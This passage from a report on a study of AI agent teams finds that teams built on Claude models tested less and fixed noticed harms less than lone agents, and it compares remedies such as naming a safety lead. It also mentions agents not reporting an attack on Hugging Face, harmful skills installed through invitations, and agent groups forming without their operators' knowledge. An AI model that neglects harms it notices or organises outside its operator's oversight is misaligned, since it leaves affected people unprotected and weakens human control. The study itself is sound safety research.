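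Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group do less to prevent harm than they would alone. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software or to try to fix a harm they had noticed. In the sepsis task, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4 when the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it. This is good evidence but not proof, because teams that ran more tests may have differed in other ways. These behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

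Several obvious remedies were unreliable:

- having agents review each other's work, even when the instructions stressed safety
- telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety
- requiring programmers to report concerns to the manager
- adding a group chat, although this helped somewhat in the sepsis task on the two most capable models

Naming a safety lead worked better. The manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the authority to change any file. In the sepsis task, teams with a safety lead caught a share of cases 26 points higher than ordinary teams did. Having the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work raised the share by 15 points, apparently by making agents more cautious, since they did no more testing than before. Using both raised it by 32 points. Using both was also the most reliable remedy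 in the news task, though on Opus 4.6 it closed only part of the gap.

All these agents ran on Claude models, and nobody was trying to recruit them. The results are still relevant to invitations, because a team could install a harmful skill if each agent assumed that another had checked it. Some of OpenAI's agents also thought that reporting the attack on Hugging Face wasn't part of their task. A safety lead might have reported it, but a group that forms without its operator's knowledge will have one only if its members choose one.

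A lead that can change any file is also an attractive target for attackers, so an operator should probably give the role to an agent that doesn't read public forums.
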